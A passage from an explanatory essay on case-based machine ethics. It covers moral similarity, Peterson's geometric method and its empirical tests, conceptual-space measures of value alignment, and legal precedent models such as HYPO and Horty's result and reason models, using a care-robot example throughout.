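The last step transfers a verdict to the new case and also identifies who did wrong. A measure based on distance or features can transfer only a label for the case as a whole. Suppose the patient instead conceals a symptom from the nurse so that the nurse will accept an early discharge. The list of features is much the same as in the first case, so a program that matched nurse with nurse would identify the nurse as the wrongdoer. Structure mapping matches the patient with the original nurse, because both conceal something, and so identifies the patient.

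People can also match things by role rather than appearance. Arthur Markman and Gentner showed people two pictures. In one, a woman receives something. In the other, a woman appears again, but a squirrel is the recipient. The two women correspond by appearance, but the first woman corresponds to the squirrel by role. What people notice also depends on what they know. Asked why a cloud is like a sponge, a typical five-year-old answers that both are round and fluffy, while an adult answers that both hold water and give it back. In another study, whether one story reminded people of another was independent of how similar they rated the two. This matters for a case-based program, which has to retrieve settled cases before it can compare them, because a good measure for comparison may be a poor one for retrieval.

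MoralDM, an early program for ethical dilemmas, used structure mapping to compare them. But two cases can share a structure and still deserve different verdicts. Friends who hide a surprise party from a guest so that the guest will accept a dinner invitation fit the pattern of the nurse and the patient exactly, yet they do nothing wrong. Someone still has to write relations that distinguish the two cases, such as whether the deceived person would object on finding out.

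### Similar in what respect?

All these measures start from a chosen set of scales, features or relations. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity", an essay from the early 1970s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that this choice alone determines the result and that similarity adds nothing to it. The essay is also available in French as Goodman (2020), *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*.

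Goodman considers the possible definitions of similarity in turn. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything else, and if they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. Counting shared properties doesn't help either if every class of objects counts as a property. Suppose the only objects are the cases A, B and N. N and A share two properties, because both belong to the class of just those two and to the class of all three, and the same is true of N and B. In a world of *n* objects, any two share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so the count can never make one pair more alike than another.

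Goodman argues that the importance of a property changes with the person and the occasion, so counting only important properties does not give a fixed measure of resemblance. At an airport, a bystander may compare suitcases by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passenger about destination. If three glasses hold water, hydrochloric acid and water with red vegetable dye, the first two look most alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third. Goodman adds that the word "similar" becomes superfluous once someone names the respect in which two things are similar. To say that two cases are similar in that both patients are competent is just to say that both patients are competent.

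Medin and colleagues accept that a claim of similarity must specify the respects in which things are similar, but argue that people settle on these respects in systematic ways. Context supplies some of them. People judge a raccoon and a snake to be much more alike when they are thinking about pets than when they have no context. Tversky found that the other available options can also affect which respects people use. When students had to choose the country most similar to Austria from Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Poland probably made people think about political systems, and Norway about geography.

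In one of Medin and colleagues' experiments, people saw different properties in the same figure depending on what they compared it with. Something similar could happen when a nurse scores the patient in case N. Slight memory trouble may look like a problem next to the clear-headed patient in case A, but like near-normal competence next to the badly confused patient in case B. The robot's formula would treat the score as fixed, even though it depended on which case the nurse had in mind.

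Medin and colleagues also answer the charge that similarity is superfluous. Most comparisons involve several respects at once, which have to be combined. Two designers can agree that harm and competence are the only relevant respects and still disagree about N because they weight them differently. Goodman's argument doesn't apply to that disagreement because it concerns a single named property.

This is a good defence of similarity as a subject for psychology, where it is enough to predict the respects in which people compare things, but in ethics they must also be the right respects. The students' answers about Austria were predictable, but we would call it a mistake if a committee's verdict on a patient changed because somebody had added a third case to the agenda. The purpose of a comparison helps more than its context in choosing the right respects. A robot deciding whether a patient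 may refuse a drug has reason to compare patients' competence but not their room numbers. But that purpose is already a moral one, and a manager planning night shifts would sort the same refusals by the time they happened. Answering Goodman's objection therefore still requires the norm of relevance that Beauchamp asked casuists to supply.

### Whether moral categories have prototypes

If people organize moral concepts around typical cases, a program that does the same will at least use categories its users recognize. There is good evidence that people organize everyday categories this way. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students decided in two sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. On intermediate items such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between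 sessions. Casuists report the same pattern for moral cases.

There is less direct evidence about moral categories. Landy and Bartels (2017), in *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, studied how people group moral violations. They started from Moral Foundations Theory, which distinguishes violations of care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and purity. The theory classes the first three as protecting individuals and the last three as holding groups together. In the first study, 372 people judged how likely someone who had committed one violation was to commit another, for example how likely a person who pushes ahead in a queue would be to drive past an injured man.

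The answers produced a different grouping. Violations of care, fairness, authority and loyalty clustered with simple rudeness, in a group Landy and Bartels provisionally called "propriety". Liberty and purity each stood apart. In a later study, people saw one violation and chose which of two others the same person was more likely to commit. When the two groupings implied different choices, people's choices fitted the new one 74% of the time. The new grouping also fitted the choices better than the other one after Landy and Bartels corrected for how common people thought each violation was.

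Landy and Bartels doubt that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines propriety, and describe its members as having a family resemblance. That fits Rosch's account, but the studies measured beliefs about what sort of person does what, not judgments of how typical a violation is or how similar two violations are. Someone might expect people who jump queues to be rude to their bosses without thinking the same moral considerations apply to both acts.

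The results also suggest that some moral categories would make poor prototypes. People estimated how likely someone who had committed one violation was to commit another of the same kind. Their average estimates were 60% to 68% for five of the six foundations but 36% for purity, slightly lower than the 38% for purity paired with authority. The purity violations included viewing deviant pornography and writing erotic poetry about a cat, and a prototype that averaged such cases might not resemble any of them.

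## Moral principles as regions in a space of cases

Landy and Bartels worked out moral categories from people's beliefs about who does what. Peterson asked people directly how morally similar two cases are, and used the answers to draw a map on which each moral principle covers a region. He took the idea from conceptual spaces, a theory of concepts developed by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors at Lund in Sweden.

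### Conceptual spaces

In a conceptual space, items are points, distance stands for dissimilarity and concepts are regions. The standard example is colour. Verheyen and Peterson describe colours as filling a cone whose three dimensions are hue, chroma (vividness) and lightness. Light blue lies near ice blue and far from mahogany red. In *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, Gärdenfors and Williams (2001) allow dimensions with only two values as well as continuous ones, and they expect people to use different spaces for different tasks.

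The regions are the Voronoi cells around each concept's prototype. *The Geography of Temperature Space* (Wright and Purver, 2022) adds that items closer to the prototype are more typical of the concept. A penguin counts as a bird because it is closer to crows and other typical birds than to typical fish. This would help explain why children learn concepts quickly, since they would need to remember only a few prototypes rather than definitions.

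With straight-line distance, the border between two cells is always straight. In the care robot example, a case is nearer to A (respect the refusal) than to B (call the nurse) when

1.6 × harm − 1.4 × competence < 0.03

Straight borders make every cell convex, meaning that if two points belong to a cell, so does every point on the line between them. This is a strong assumption about moral principles, because it implies that a principle governing two cases must also govern every case directly between them.

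### Peterson's geometric method

Peterson (2017), in *Moralens geometri* ("The geometry of morality"), gives applied ethics the modest task of identifying which actions we have the strongest moral reasons to believe are right in a concrete situation, given limited and sometimes unreliable information. Nobody knows for certain which general moral theory is correct, so Peterson doesn't try to deduce the answer from one. He borrows paradigm cases from casuistry and "mid-level" principles from Beauchamp and James Childress's work in bioethics. Beauchamp and Childress treat their principles as *prima facie* and weigh them against each other in each case. Peterson objects that it is unclear what this weighing involves. In his method, the paradigm case nearest to the situation determines which principle applies, and ideally the others get no weight.

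Peterson proposes five principles for the ethics of technology. Each gives a condition that a technological intervention must meet to be morally right:

- *Cost-benefit.* Its benefits exceed its costs, for everyone affected, by more than those of any alternative.
- *Precautionary.* People take reasonable measures against threats that are uncertain but not negligible.
- *Sustainability.* It causes no significant long-term depletion of natural, social or economic resources.
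- *Autonomy.* It does not reduce the independence, self-governance or freedom of the people affected.
- *Fairness.* It does not create unfair inequalities among them.

The method then has five steps:

1. Choose paradigm cases.
2. Name the principle that best explains the verdict in each one.
3. Ask people to rate how similar the cases are, in pairs, from a moral point of view.
4. Place the cases in a space so that the distances match the ratings as well as possible.
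5. Divide the space into Voronoi cells around the paradigms. Each case comes under the principle whose cell it falls in.

For the third step, Peterson had 583 students at Texas A&M University compare ten cases about technology. Between 30 and 52 students rated each pair on a scale from 0 (fully similar) to 7 (no moral similarity). The average ratings ran from 0.9 to 4.8, and the standard deviation for each pair was a little over 1.

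The fourth step uses multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique for turning a table of similarities into a map. Peterson compares it to measuring the distances between ten remote towns along the ground and then drawing them on flat paper. The Earth is curved, so the paper map will contain errors, and the technique looks for the arrangement that keeps them small. A common measure of the remaining error is

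stress = √( Σ (f(*s*ᵢⱼ) − *d*ᵢⱼ)² ÷ Σ *d*ᵢⱼ² )

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the rated similarity of cases *i* and *j*, f converts it to a distance, and *d*ᵢⱼ is their distance on the map. The sums run over all pairs.

A map needs enough dimensions to show how dissimilar the cases are. Three cases that are all equally dissimilar from one another fit on a flat map as the corners of a triangle. Adding a fourth case equally dissimilar from the others requires a third dimension, and adding a fifth case requires a fourth dimension. Peterson uses two or three dimensions because people find more than that hard to handle.

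Peterson begins with the distances and interprets the dimensions afterwards, whereas researchers who study colour already know at the start that hue and lightness matter. In a review of Peterson's book *The Ethics of Technology* for *Philosophy in Review*, Brendan Shea (2019) reports that Peterson interprets the dimensions as roughly freedom, uncertainty and time. Shea finds this interpretation plausible but wants more argument for it.

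### Where to put a paradigm

Peterson has two ways of locating a paradigm. In the *ex ante* method, the researcher picks it before doing any geometry. One of the ten cases concerned the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers ignored an engineer's unproven warning about a leaking seal. Of the 583 students, 89.5% chose the precautionary principle for this case, which Peterson considers close enough to unanimity to make it a paradigm.

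In the *ex post* method, the researcher collects the cases to which most people applied a principle and places the paradigm at their mean position. Like any averaged prototype, the paradigm may not match any case that anyone has judged. But the researcher can use it to check consistency, by seeing whether each case is nearest to the mean for the principle that most people applied to it. When Peterson tried this, two of the cases to which most students had applied the precautionary principle fell outside its cell, one under sustainability and the other under fairness. All the other cases fell under the principle that most students had applied.

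One passage in the book starts from non-paradigmatic cases and the next starts from paradigms. Lokhorst sees this as a contradiction, but the first passage describes the *ex post* method and the second fits the *ex ante* one. A more serious difficulty is that *ex ante* paradigms may not be clear to everyone. According to Shea, Peterson treats a climate change case as an *ex ante* paradigm for sustainability, yet only 41% of the professional philosophers he surveyed applied that principle to it. Peterson suggests this is because many of them were American and Americans tend to be sceptical about climate change, but Shea doubts that this explains the judgments of professional philosophers. Peterson's definition requires a paradigm to be beyond doubt, and a case on which most experts choose another answer does not meet that requirement.

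### From a principle to a verdict

A cell determines which principle governs a case, but not how to apply it. Suppose the manager of a chemical plant receives an unproven warning about a valve, and the case falls in the precautionary cell. The principle calls for reasonable measures. Shutting the plant for a week might be reasonable, or an extra inspection might be enough, and the map doesn't show which. Shrader-Frechette makes this complaint about most of the principles, which depend on words such as "reasonable", "significant" and "unfair".

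The care robot in the earlier example copied a verdict straight from the nearest settled case, but a machine that used Peterson's method would need a second component to work out what the principle requires. This follows from Peterson's view of casuistry. He accepts that applied ethics can start from paradigms but, as Shea notes, rejects the strong casuist claim that there are no general principles for evaluating cases. Peterson thinks applied ethics needs precise general principles.

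### Overlapping regions and degrees of rightness

A principle may have several paradigms, perhaps because people can interpret it in more than one way. Verheyen and Peterson handle this by drawing a separate map for every combination of paradigms, taking one per principle. The share of maps on which a case falls under a principle is a rough measure of how far the principle applies to that case.

For example, suppose a case lies at distances 1 and 3 from the two precautionary paradigms, at 2 and 4 from the two cost-benefit paradigms, and far from all the others. The precautionary paradigm is nearer in three of the four combinations (1 against 2, 1 against 4, and 3 against 4), and the cost-benefit paradigm is nearer in the fourth (3 against 2). So the precautionary principle applies to degree 0.75 and the cost-benefit principle to degree 0.25. Verheyen and Peterson think the Challenger case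 would probably move into such a grey area if its description included the cost of postponing the launch.

Peterson thinks that where regions overlap, two conclusive moral considerations oppose each other, and some actions are both right and wrong to a degree. The same applies to a case exactly on a border. Shrader-Frechette quotes him as writing in the book that the agent may then "randomize among all these acts" so long as each conflicting principle "gets its due". She asks why a clash between the fossil fuel industry's appeal to costs and climate scientists' appeal to fairness should make it somewhat wrong to halt climate change.

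She seems to be right that the geometry doesn't support this conclusion. The figure of 0.75 reflects how much the classification depends on which paradigm one uses. Adding a second copy of the more distant precautionary paradigm would lower it to 0.67 without changing the case. Two principles can also overlap without disagreeing. If precaution and cost-benefit analysis both favour delaying a launch, there is no reason to call the delay partly wrong.

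### Verheyen and Peterson's experiment

Verheyen and Peterson tested whether people's judgments produce such a map. They recruited 475 students from a compulsory engineering ethics course at Texas A&M and excluded those who failed an attention check, had not understood the instructions or admitted to making too little effort, which left 392.

The students read ten short cases, two for each principle. Verheyen and Peterson tried to choose two cases for each principle that had little in common on the surface. The autonomy cases, for example, were about internet censorship in China and a Texas law that stopped the city of Denton from banning fracking. Every student rated all 45 possible pairs of cases for moral similarity on a seven-point scale, with instructions to ignore accidental factual, physical or historical similarities. They also chose one of the five principles, or "none", for each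 case. The 173 students in Survey A chose principles first, while the 219 in Survey B rated similarity before seeing the principles.

**Agreement.** The averaged ratings had a reliability of .99, where 1 is perfect. Verheyen and Peterson obtained this by splitting the students into halves, correlating the two sets of averages and correcting for the smaller groups. Yet the average correlation between two individual students was only .29 in Survey A and .23 in Survey B. These figures are compatible, because individual differences cancel out in an average. When the ratings of *k* people correlate with one another at *r* on average, the reliability of their mean is roughly

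*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* at .29 and 173 students, this gives .986. With 17 students it gives .87, close to the .88 that Verheyen and Peterson found in samples of that size. So another large class of similar students would produce nearly the same averages, but any two students might disagree a good deal. A correlation of .29 means that one student's ratings account for only about 8% of the variation in another's.

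**Fit.** In two dimensions, the stress was .155 for Survey A and .167 for Survey B. In three dimensions, it was .088 for both. Maps of random numbers had an average stress of .235 in two dimensions and .140 in three. The conventional cut-offs are three standard deviations below those averages, at .174 and .092, so the students' maps passed, though only narrowly in three dimensions. They also passed a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the ratings among the pairs of cases and redraws the map. Shuffled ratings fitted as well as the real ones less than once in 1,000 attempts.

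In three dimensions, the two cases for each principle lay close together in both surveys, so students grouped the cases in much the same way whether or not they had just read the principles. This is the study's best evidence for Peterson's view. However, the wording of the cases may have contributed to the result. The Denton question is about restricting the "independence, self-governance and freedom" of property owners, which repeats the key terms of the autonomy principle, and the China question is also about limiting people's freedom. Students could have matched the two cases on the word "freedom" without having a principle of autonomy in mind.

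On a two-dimensional map, the autonomy and fairness cases overlapped. Verheyen and Peterson suggest that two dimensions may leave out something that separates these principles, or that four principles would be enough. Five principles that all differed equally from one another would need four dimensions, so it isn't surprising that two were too few.

**Choice of principle.** For each case, more students chose the intended principle than any other answer, but the majorities varied widely:

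| Case | Intended principle | Chose it (A, B) | Most common alternative (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety features in cars | Cost-benefit | 58%, 68% | Precautionary (27%, 22%) |
| Cost of CO₂ emissions | Cost-benefit | 46%, 55% | Sustainability (33%, 27%) |
| Challenger | Precautionary | 86%, 82% | None (6%, 11%) |
| Solvent that may cause cancer | Precautionary | 86%, 79% | Sustainability (6%, 7%) |
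| Florida water project | Sustainability | 75%, 76% | Cost-benefit (13%, 10%) |
| Biofuels | Sustainability | 73%, 76% | Cost-benefit (15%, 14%) |
| Censorship in China | Autonomy | 83%, 81% | Fairness (10%, 11%) |
| Fracking in Denton | Autonomy | 69%, 78% | Sustainability (12%), fairness (10%) |
| Rural broadband | Fairness | 65%, 66% | Cost-benefit (19%, 14%) |
| SpaceX launchpad | Fairness | 62%, 59% | Autonomy (17%, 23%) |

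Only 9% of the students chose the intended principle for all ten supposed paradigm cases, though the average student matched about seven. If students' choices on different cases had been unrelated, the percentages in the table imply that about 2.5% of students in Survey A and 3.4% in Survey B would have had perfect scores. The actual figures were 8% and 10%, so some students did share the whole scheme. The emissions case is hardly a paradigm, since fewer than half the students in Survey A applied the cost-benefit principle to it.

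Each principle has a pair of paradigm cases, so choosing one case per principle gives 32 possible sets of five. When Verheyen and Peterson drew maps from these smaller sets, the large majority failed the permutation test, meaning their structure was not clearly better than that of shuffled ratings. This may be partly because five cases provide only ten ratings to shuffle, compared with 45 for the full set. But Verheyen and Peterson also found that the full maps represented small dissimilarities better than large ones. They conclude that most of the structure is local and comes from the closeness of the two cases in each pair.

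This is a serious problem for the last step of the method, because classifying a hard case requires knowing how far it is from several paradigms, and the maps are least accurate for distances of that kind. The study gives good evidence that students recognize pairs of similar cases, but much weaker evidence about where the five regions lie relative to one another. All ten cases were also meant as paradigms, so the study doesn't test whether the map puts harder cases in the right cell.

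Small groups of raters often failed to produce a usable map. With random samples of 20 students, 41% of the two-dimensional maps from Survey A and 30% of those from Survey B failed at least one of the tests. For three-dimensional maps, the failure rates were 50% and 37%. With 80 students, the rates fell to between 1% and 14%. A hospital ethics committee would be too small to produce a dependable map of its own.

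### Whether people share a concept of moral similarity

Shrader-Frechette, following Goodman, asks in what respect the cases are supposed to be similar. One student might compare two cases by their potential for catastrophe and another by their fairness. If so, the students are using the same label for different concepts, and there is little justification for averaging their answers. Lokhorst quotes this objection with approval and adds more than a hundred virtues, from acceptance to zeal, that one might use to compare cases.

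Peterson has replied that the critics are unfamiliar with a widely used technique. Researchers who use multidimensional scaling often leave the dimensions unspecified and look for them in the results. He also doubts that people can make accurate comparisons along dimensions someone else has chosen. Shrader-Frechette answers that if people can't judge similarity in a named respect, there is no reason to trust their judgments when the respect is unnamed.

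High reliability alone doesn't answer her objection, although Verheyen and Peterson present theirs as evidence against her. If half the students rated every pair by danger and the other half by fairness, any two large random groups would contain about the same mixture. Their averages would agree almost perfectly, even though the shared map would match no individual student's judgments.

A second analysis provides a better reply to her. It uses individual differences scaling, which gives each person a weight for every dimension of the group's map, stretching or compressing the map to fit that person's ratings. A student who ignored fairness should get a weight near zero on any dimension that represented it, but the lowest weight in the analysis was .76. Students whose ratings fitted the group map poorly also tended to choose more unintended principles, with correlations between .26 and .35.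 These results suggest that most students relied on similar considerations but weighted them differently.

It is still not clear what those considerations were. Verheyen and Peterson built another map from the students' choices of principle alone, counting two cases as similar whenever a student had applied the same principle to both. It closely resembled the map based on similarity ratings. Perhaps the students judged cases similar because they already thought the same principle applied. If so, the ratings would show which principles people accept, but they wouldn't provide an independent way of finding the right one. They would also depend on a norm of relevance that nobody can inspect, because it exists only in the raters' heads.

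Verheyen and Peterson agree that their data on what students think do not by themselves show what is right. One use they propose, checking whether people apply the same principle to cases they themselves consider similar, does not require assuming that those people are right. Using the data to decide new cases requires the further premise that people's similarity judgments are reasonably accurate on average. In his book, Peterson calls it fairly likely that most people get most comparisons approximately right but, as Shrader-Frechette points out, declines to say whether majority opinion is a good guide to the correct moral view.

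### Why these five principles

Peterson claims that the five principles are necessary and jointly sufficient for analysing ethical issues about technology. Lokhorst sees no proof of this. He argues that four or six principles would divide the space into cells just as neatly, and Peterson's five look to him like a list of fashionable topics in engineering ethics. He asks why Peterson did not use a method such as factor analysis to find which principles matter. Shrader-Frechette adds that Peterson's book does not discuss informed consent, and that only one of its 15 case descriptions could be read as mentioning a lack of consent to a health risk.

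Verheyen and Peterson describe the list of five principles as open-ended, and would revise it if new cases turned out to be very unlike all the existing paradigms. Students in their study chose "none of the principles" only 3% to 4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the list is complete, because Verheyen and Peterson had selected each case to suit one of the five principles. Ten cases about consent and privacy might have produced a very different map. A fairer test would take cases from a source compiled without the five principles in mind, such as a year of complaints to an engineering regulator, and see what clusters appear.

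Some philosophers would object to having five principles because they think, as Kant and John Stuart Mill did, that there is only one. Verheyen and Peterson reply that a single principle cannot explain their data, because people who used one would rate two cases as fully similar if both satisfied it and as maximally dissimilar if only one did. The students gave many intermediate ratings. But a follower of Mill could also give intermediate ratings, by comparing how much happiness was at stake in each case. And Mill's theory is about what makes acts right, so it could be true even if the students used several principles to judge them.

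### Where the weighing happens

Shea doubts that Peterson has got rid of weighing. He found that people still have to balance competing considerations in the actual cases the book discusses. They might do so when they disagree about which paradigm is most similar, or when the meaning of a word such as "fair" shifts from one part of the space to another. Peterson also makes room for rights by adding "filters" that change the description of a case or the available options before the cost-benefit principle applies, but deciding what to filter out is another way of deciding what matters more.

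Verheyen and Peterson largely concede the point. They admit that their account does not capture how people balance considerations, and that the similarity judgments describe the situation after they have done so. A student who rates a new case as closer to Challenger than to the car safety case may therefore have already decided that uncertainty matters more than cost. Peterson's complaint that weighing is obscure applies to that rating as well.

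The method does have one advantage over unrecorded judgment, which is that other people can compare a numerical rating with the rater's other answers and may find inconsistencies. A committee that simply announces that autonomy outweighs welfare leaves less to check. But a program can't use the method to do the weighing, because people have to do it before the program receives any distances.

They would also have to repeat this for every new case. Comparing all pairs among 100 cases takes 4,950 ratings, and a dependable map needs dozens of raters for each pair. *Cheaper Spaces* describes a quicker technique, in which people arrange items on a surface so that the distances between them reflect their similarity. But a flat surface gives each person only two dimensions, and the students' autonomy and fairness cases overlapped on two-dimensional maps. Peterson's book suggests that computers might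 eventually take over the comparisons. Shea thinks the method is not ready for this kind of algorithmic use.

### Maps as a measure of value alignment

In 2023 Peterson and Gärdenfors proposed using conceptual spaces to measure value alignment. Such a measure could be useful even if the map were a poor guide to hard cases, because it only needs to compare a machine's judgments with people's. In a simplified version, a language model rates the same 45 pairs as the students, and a researcher draws a map from its answers. The researcher rotates and rescales the two maps to line them up, then either counts how many cases fall in the same cell on both or measures how far each case has moved. If a model shifts every case slightly without moving any across a border, it gets a perfect score on the first measure but not on the second.

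Any such score depends on whose map is the standard. Levine (2026), in *Measuring AI Values*, observes that "align AI with human values" stops being clear as soon as someone asks what values are, what alignment is and whose values count. In Verheyen and Peterson's study, the humans were engineering students from a class that was 78% male. The 240 philosophers Peterson surveyed gave nearly the same similarity ratings as his students, which is some evidence that the map is not peculiar to engineers. It is weaker evidence about people outside universities or in other countries. The map could also go out of date. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), which analyses 172 articles, defines alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents, and a map drawn from a single survey would record only one moment in that process.

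A single score can also hide where a model goes wrong. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) compares how language models and people organize their values by forcing both to rank statements by priority. Within the same model, the trade-offs matched people's in some regions of the moral space, but matched only weakly or were reversed in others. The paper recommends treating alignment as a diagnostic map. For example, a care robot's model might agree with people about fairness and sustainability but reverse their judgments about autonomy. It could then get a respectable overall score and still be unfit to deal with patients who refuse medicine.

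*Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (2025) builds on Gärdenfors but replaces the single shared map with a separate value space for each agent, in which a vector's length represents how important a concept is to that agent. A linear transformation maps one agent's space to another's. This allows for deeper differences than Verheyen and Peterson's analysis, which could only stretch or compress shared dimensions. A linear transformation can also mix dimensions, so that what one person treats purely as harm is partly unfairness to another. In three dimensions, it has nine adjustable numbers per person, while stretching has three. It would therefore fit almost any student better, but a good fit would be weaker evidence that the students had anything in common.

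Warglien and Gärdenfors (2013), in *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds*, argue that people with different spaces can still generally agree on a joint meaning, provided that their concepts are convex. A principle with one paradigm meets this condition, since its region is a single Voronoi cell. With two paradigms, the region joins two cells and may not be convex, because it can have a dent or a gap. Verheyen and Peterson needed two paradigms per principle to get a map that passed their tests, so Warglien and Gärdenfors's result may not apply to the principles they found.

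## How past decisions constrain later ones

Peterson's method needs similarity ratings from dozens of people for every new case. Lawyers instead compare cases by pointing to facts that help one side or the other. Researchers in AI and law have modeled this practice in programs and later in logic. Their basic unit is the factor, a feature of a case that always favors the same side.

### Citing and distinguishing in HYPO

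Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built HYPO in the 1980s to generate arguments about American trade secrets cases, in which one company (the plaintiff) accuses another (the defendant) of misusing its confidential information. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* explains that the program does not compare raw facts because cases with very different facts can still be relevantly similar. In one line of cases, judges treated a scaffold, an elevator, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as relevantly similar to a car, because all of them were dangerous but did not look dangerous.

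HYPO describes a case by dimensions, scales that run from what favours one side to what favours the other. For example, the more outsiders the plaintiff told about the secret, the weaker the claim. The program had 13 dimensions and 33 cases, far too few cases to draw a boundary between the two sides statistically. A later program, CATO, introduced factors, which are closely related to dimensions but are simply present or absent (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2006, *Case-based reasoning and law*).

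HYPO builds an argument in three steps:

1. One side cites a precedent that it would like the court to follow.
2. The other side distinguishes that precedent and cites counterexamples.
3. The first side answers, usually by distinguishing the counterexamples.

In *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications*, Prakken (2025) describes a trade secret dispute. The plaintiff cites Bryce, an earlier case that the plaintiff won, and argues that in both cases the plaintiff took security measures and the defendant knew the information was confidential. The defendant replies that Bryce also involved a nondisclosure agreement, and that the information in the present case is easy to work out from the product. The defendant then cites Robinson, where the plaintiff lost after revealing the secret during negotiations. The plaintiff answers that, unlike in Robinson, there were security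 measures in the present case.

When choosing which precedents to cite, HYPO ranks one as more "on point" than another only if it shares with the new case every dimension the other shares, plus at least one more. In a dispute about rivets, a precedent with three shared dimensions did not outrank one with two, because it lacked at least one of those two. This rule avoids assigning weights to dimensions, but it leaves many pairs of precedents unranked.

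Differences between cases also favor one side or the other. If the new plaintiff took stronger security measures than the plaintiff in Bryce, the defendant cannot use that difference to avoid the precedent. The difference makes the plaintiff's argument *a fortiori*, because if the earlier plaintiff deserved to win, the new one deserves it even more. In Tversky's contrast model, every unshared feature lowers the similarity, whichever side it favors.

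CATO could also play down a distinction. The plaintiff might concede that there was no agreement this time but point out that the security measures equally show an effort to keep the secret. Both programs produce arguments for each side and leave the decision to a person.

### The result model

The philosopher John Horty asked when precedents leave a court no choice. In the simpler of his two answers, the result model, a precedent forces its verdict on a new case if nobody can distinguish it. Let *G* be the precedent's factors, *F* the new case's factors, and *s* the winning side. The precedent forces a verdict for *s* when

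*G*(for *s*) ⊆ *F*(for *s*) and *F*(against *s*) ⊆ *G*(against *s*)

A precedent forces the same verdict in a new case only if the new case has every factor that favoured the winning side in the precedent and no factor against that side that the precedent lacked. A verdict is allowed whenever no precedent forces the opposite one.

The same test works for dimensions, including the care robot's two scores, if harm always counts towards calling the nurse and competence always counts towards respecting the refusal. Case N, the patient with slight memory trouble who refuses an antibiotic, scored (0.6, 0.7). N involves more harm than settled case A, so A does not require the robot to respect the refusal. N also involves less harm and more competence than B, so B does not require the robot to call the nurse. The result model therefore allows either decision, whereas the nearest-case method gave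 N a verdict by a narrow margin.

Relying on distance can also give a verdict that the result model rules out. Suppose an ethics committee settles two cases, each scored for the importance of the drug and the competence of the patient. A patient with moderate memory trouble may refuse a vital drug (0.9, 0.6), but the robot should call a nurse when a severely confused patient refuses a mild sleeping pill (0.1, 0.1). A third patient, as competent as the first, now refuses the sleeping pill (0.1, 0.6). This case is 0.5 from the confused patient's and 0.8 from the other, so the nearest-case method calls the nurse. Yet someone who may refuse a vital drug may surely refuse a sleeping pill. The result model correctly allows the refusal without any weights, because it uses only whether a higher score on each scale counts for or against allowing it.

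Precedential constraint often fails to settle a case. Prakken describes a master's project by Joep Nouwens on 15,843 decisions about fitness to drive, with 123 dimensions such as eyesight and epileptic attacks. Nouwens used 80% of the cases as precedents and tried to predict the rest. Copying the verdict of the most similar precedent predicted 92% of the decisions correctly. Precedential constraint needed a fallback when the precedents allowed both verdicts or forced both. It predicted 70% correctly when the fallback was "fit", 64% when it was "unfit", and 91% when it was the verdict of the most similar precedent. Exactly one of "fit" and "unfit" is correct for each case, so these figures imply that the fallback handled roughly between half and two thirds of the test set.

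Adding constraint therefore did not improve accuracy here. But accuracy meant agreement with the licensing office's decisions. Prakken warns that predicting such decisions is evidence of a legally correct model only if the program and the people use the same knowledge and reason with it in the same way. A similarity measure that matches 92% of past decisions can still treat a stronger case worse than a weaker one.

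### The reason model

Judges usually explain their decisions, and the result model ignores the explanation. In Horty's reason model, a precedent has three parts: the factors present, the verdict, and a stated reason, which consists of one or more of the winning side's factors. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, sets out how such a precedent ranks sets of factors. If the case has factors *X* and the stated reason is *R*, then for any set *L* of factors on the losing side and any set *W* on the winning side,

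*L* ranks below *W* when *L* ⊆ *X* and *R* ⊆ *W*

The stated reason, and any set of winning factors that includes it, outranks all the losing side's factors in that case. A later decision is permitted only if it keeps the ranking consistent, meaning that no two sets of factors outrank each other. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) points out that the result model is the special case in which the stated reason contains all the winning factors.

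For an example, suppose that the care robot's designers replace its two scores with ten factors:

| For respecting the refusal | For escalating |
|---|---|
| r1: the patient can explain the choice | e1: the illness is serious |
| r2: the patient has refused this drug before | e2: the patient has memory trouble |
| r3: the drug has unpleasant side effects | e3: the patient has just started a sedative |
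| r4: a close relative supports the refusal | e4: nobody will check on the patient until morning |
| r5: a later dose would work as well | e5: the illness could spread to others |

The committee has decided one case, P, with factors r1, r2, r3, e1 and e2. It told the robot to respect the refusal because the patient could explain the choice (r1). Three new cases then come up:

| New case | Factors | Result model | Reason model |
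|---|---|---|---|
| K | r1, r2, r3, r4, e1 | Respect | Respect |
| L | r1, r4, e1, e2 | Either | Respect |
| M | r1, r2, r3, e1, e2, e3 | Either | Either |

K has everything that favoured respect in P, plus a supportive relative, and K's patient has no memory trouble. The case for respect is at least as strong in K as in P, so both models force respect.

L lacks the earlier refusals and the side effects. Under the result model, the robot can distinguish P on those grounds. Under the reason model it can't, because the committee did not rely on them. The committee's decision in P ranked {r1} above {e1, e2}. Escalating in L, for whatever reason, would contradict P by reversing that ranking.

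In M, the patient has just started a sedative, and P doesn't show how much that matters. The robot can reach either verdict, but the reason model still limits how it can justify its choice. It can cite the sedative as a reason to escalate. The serious illness and memory trouble are not enough on their own, because the decision in P already ranked those two factors below r1.

The reason model settles more cases because it takes the stated reason as the full basis for the decision. If the committee named r1 for brevity but based its decision on all three factors, the model will apply P to patients the committee would have treated differently. Caputo expects that committees will often agree on a verdict but not on a principle. Such a committee has no single reason to record, so its decisions can constrain the robot only through the weaker result model.

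### Distinguishing as a formal move

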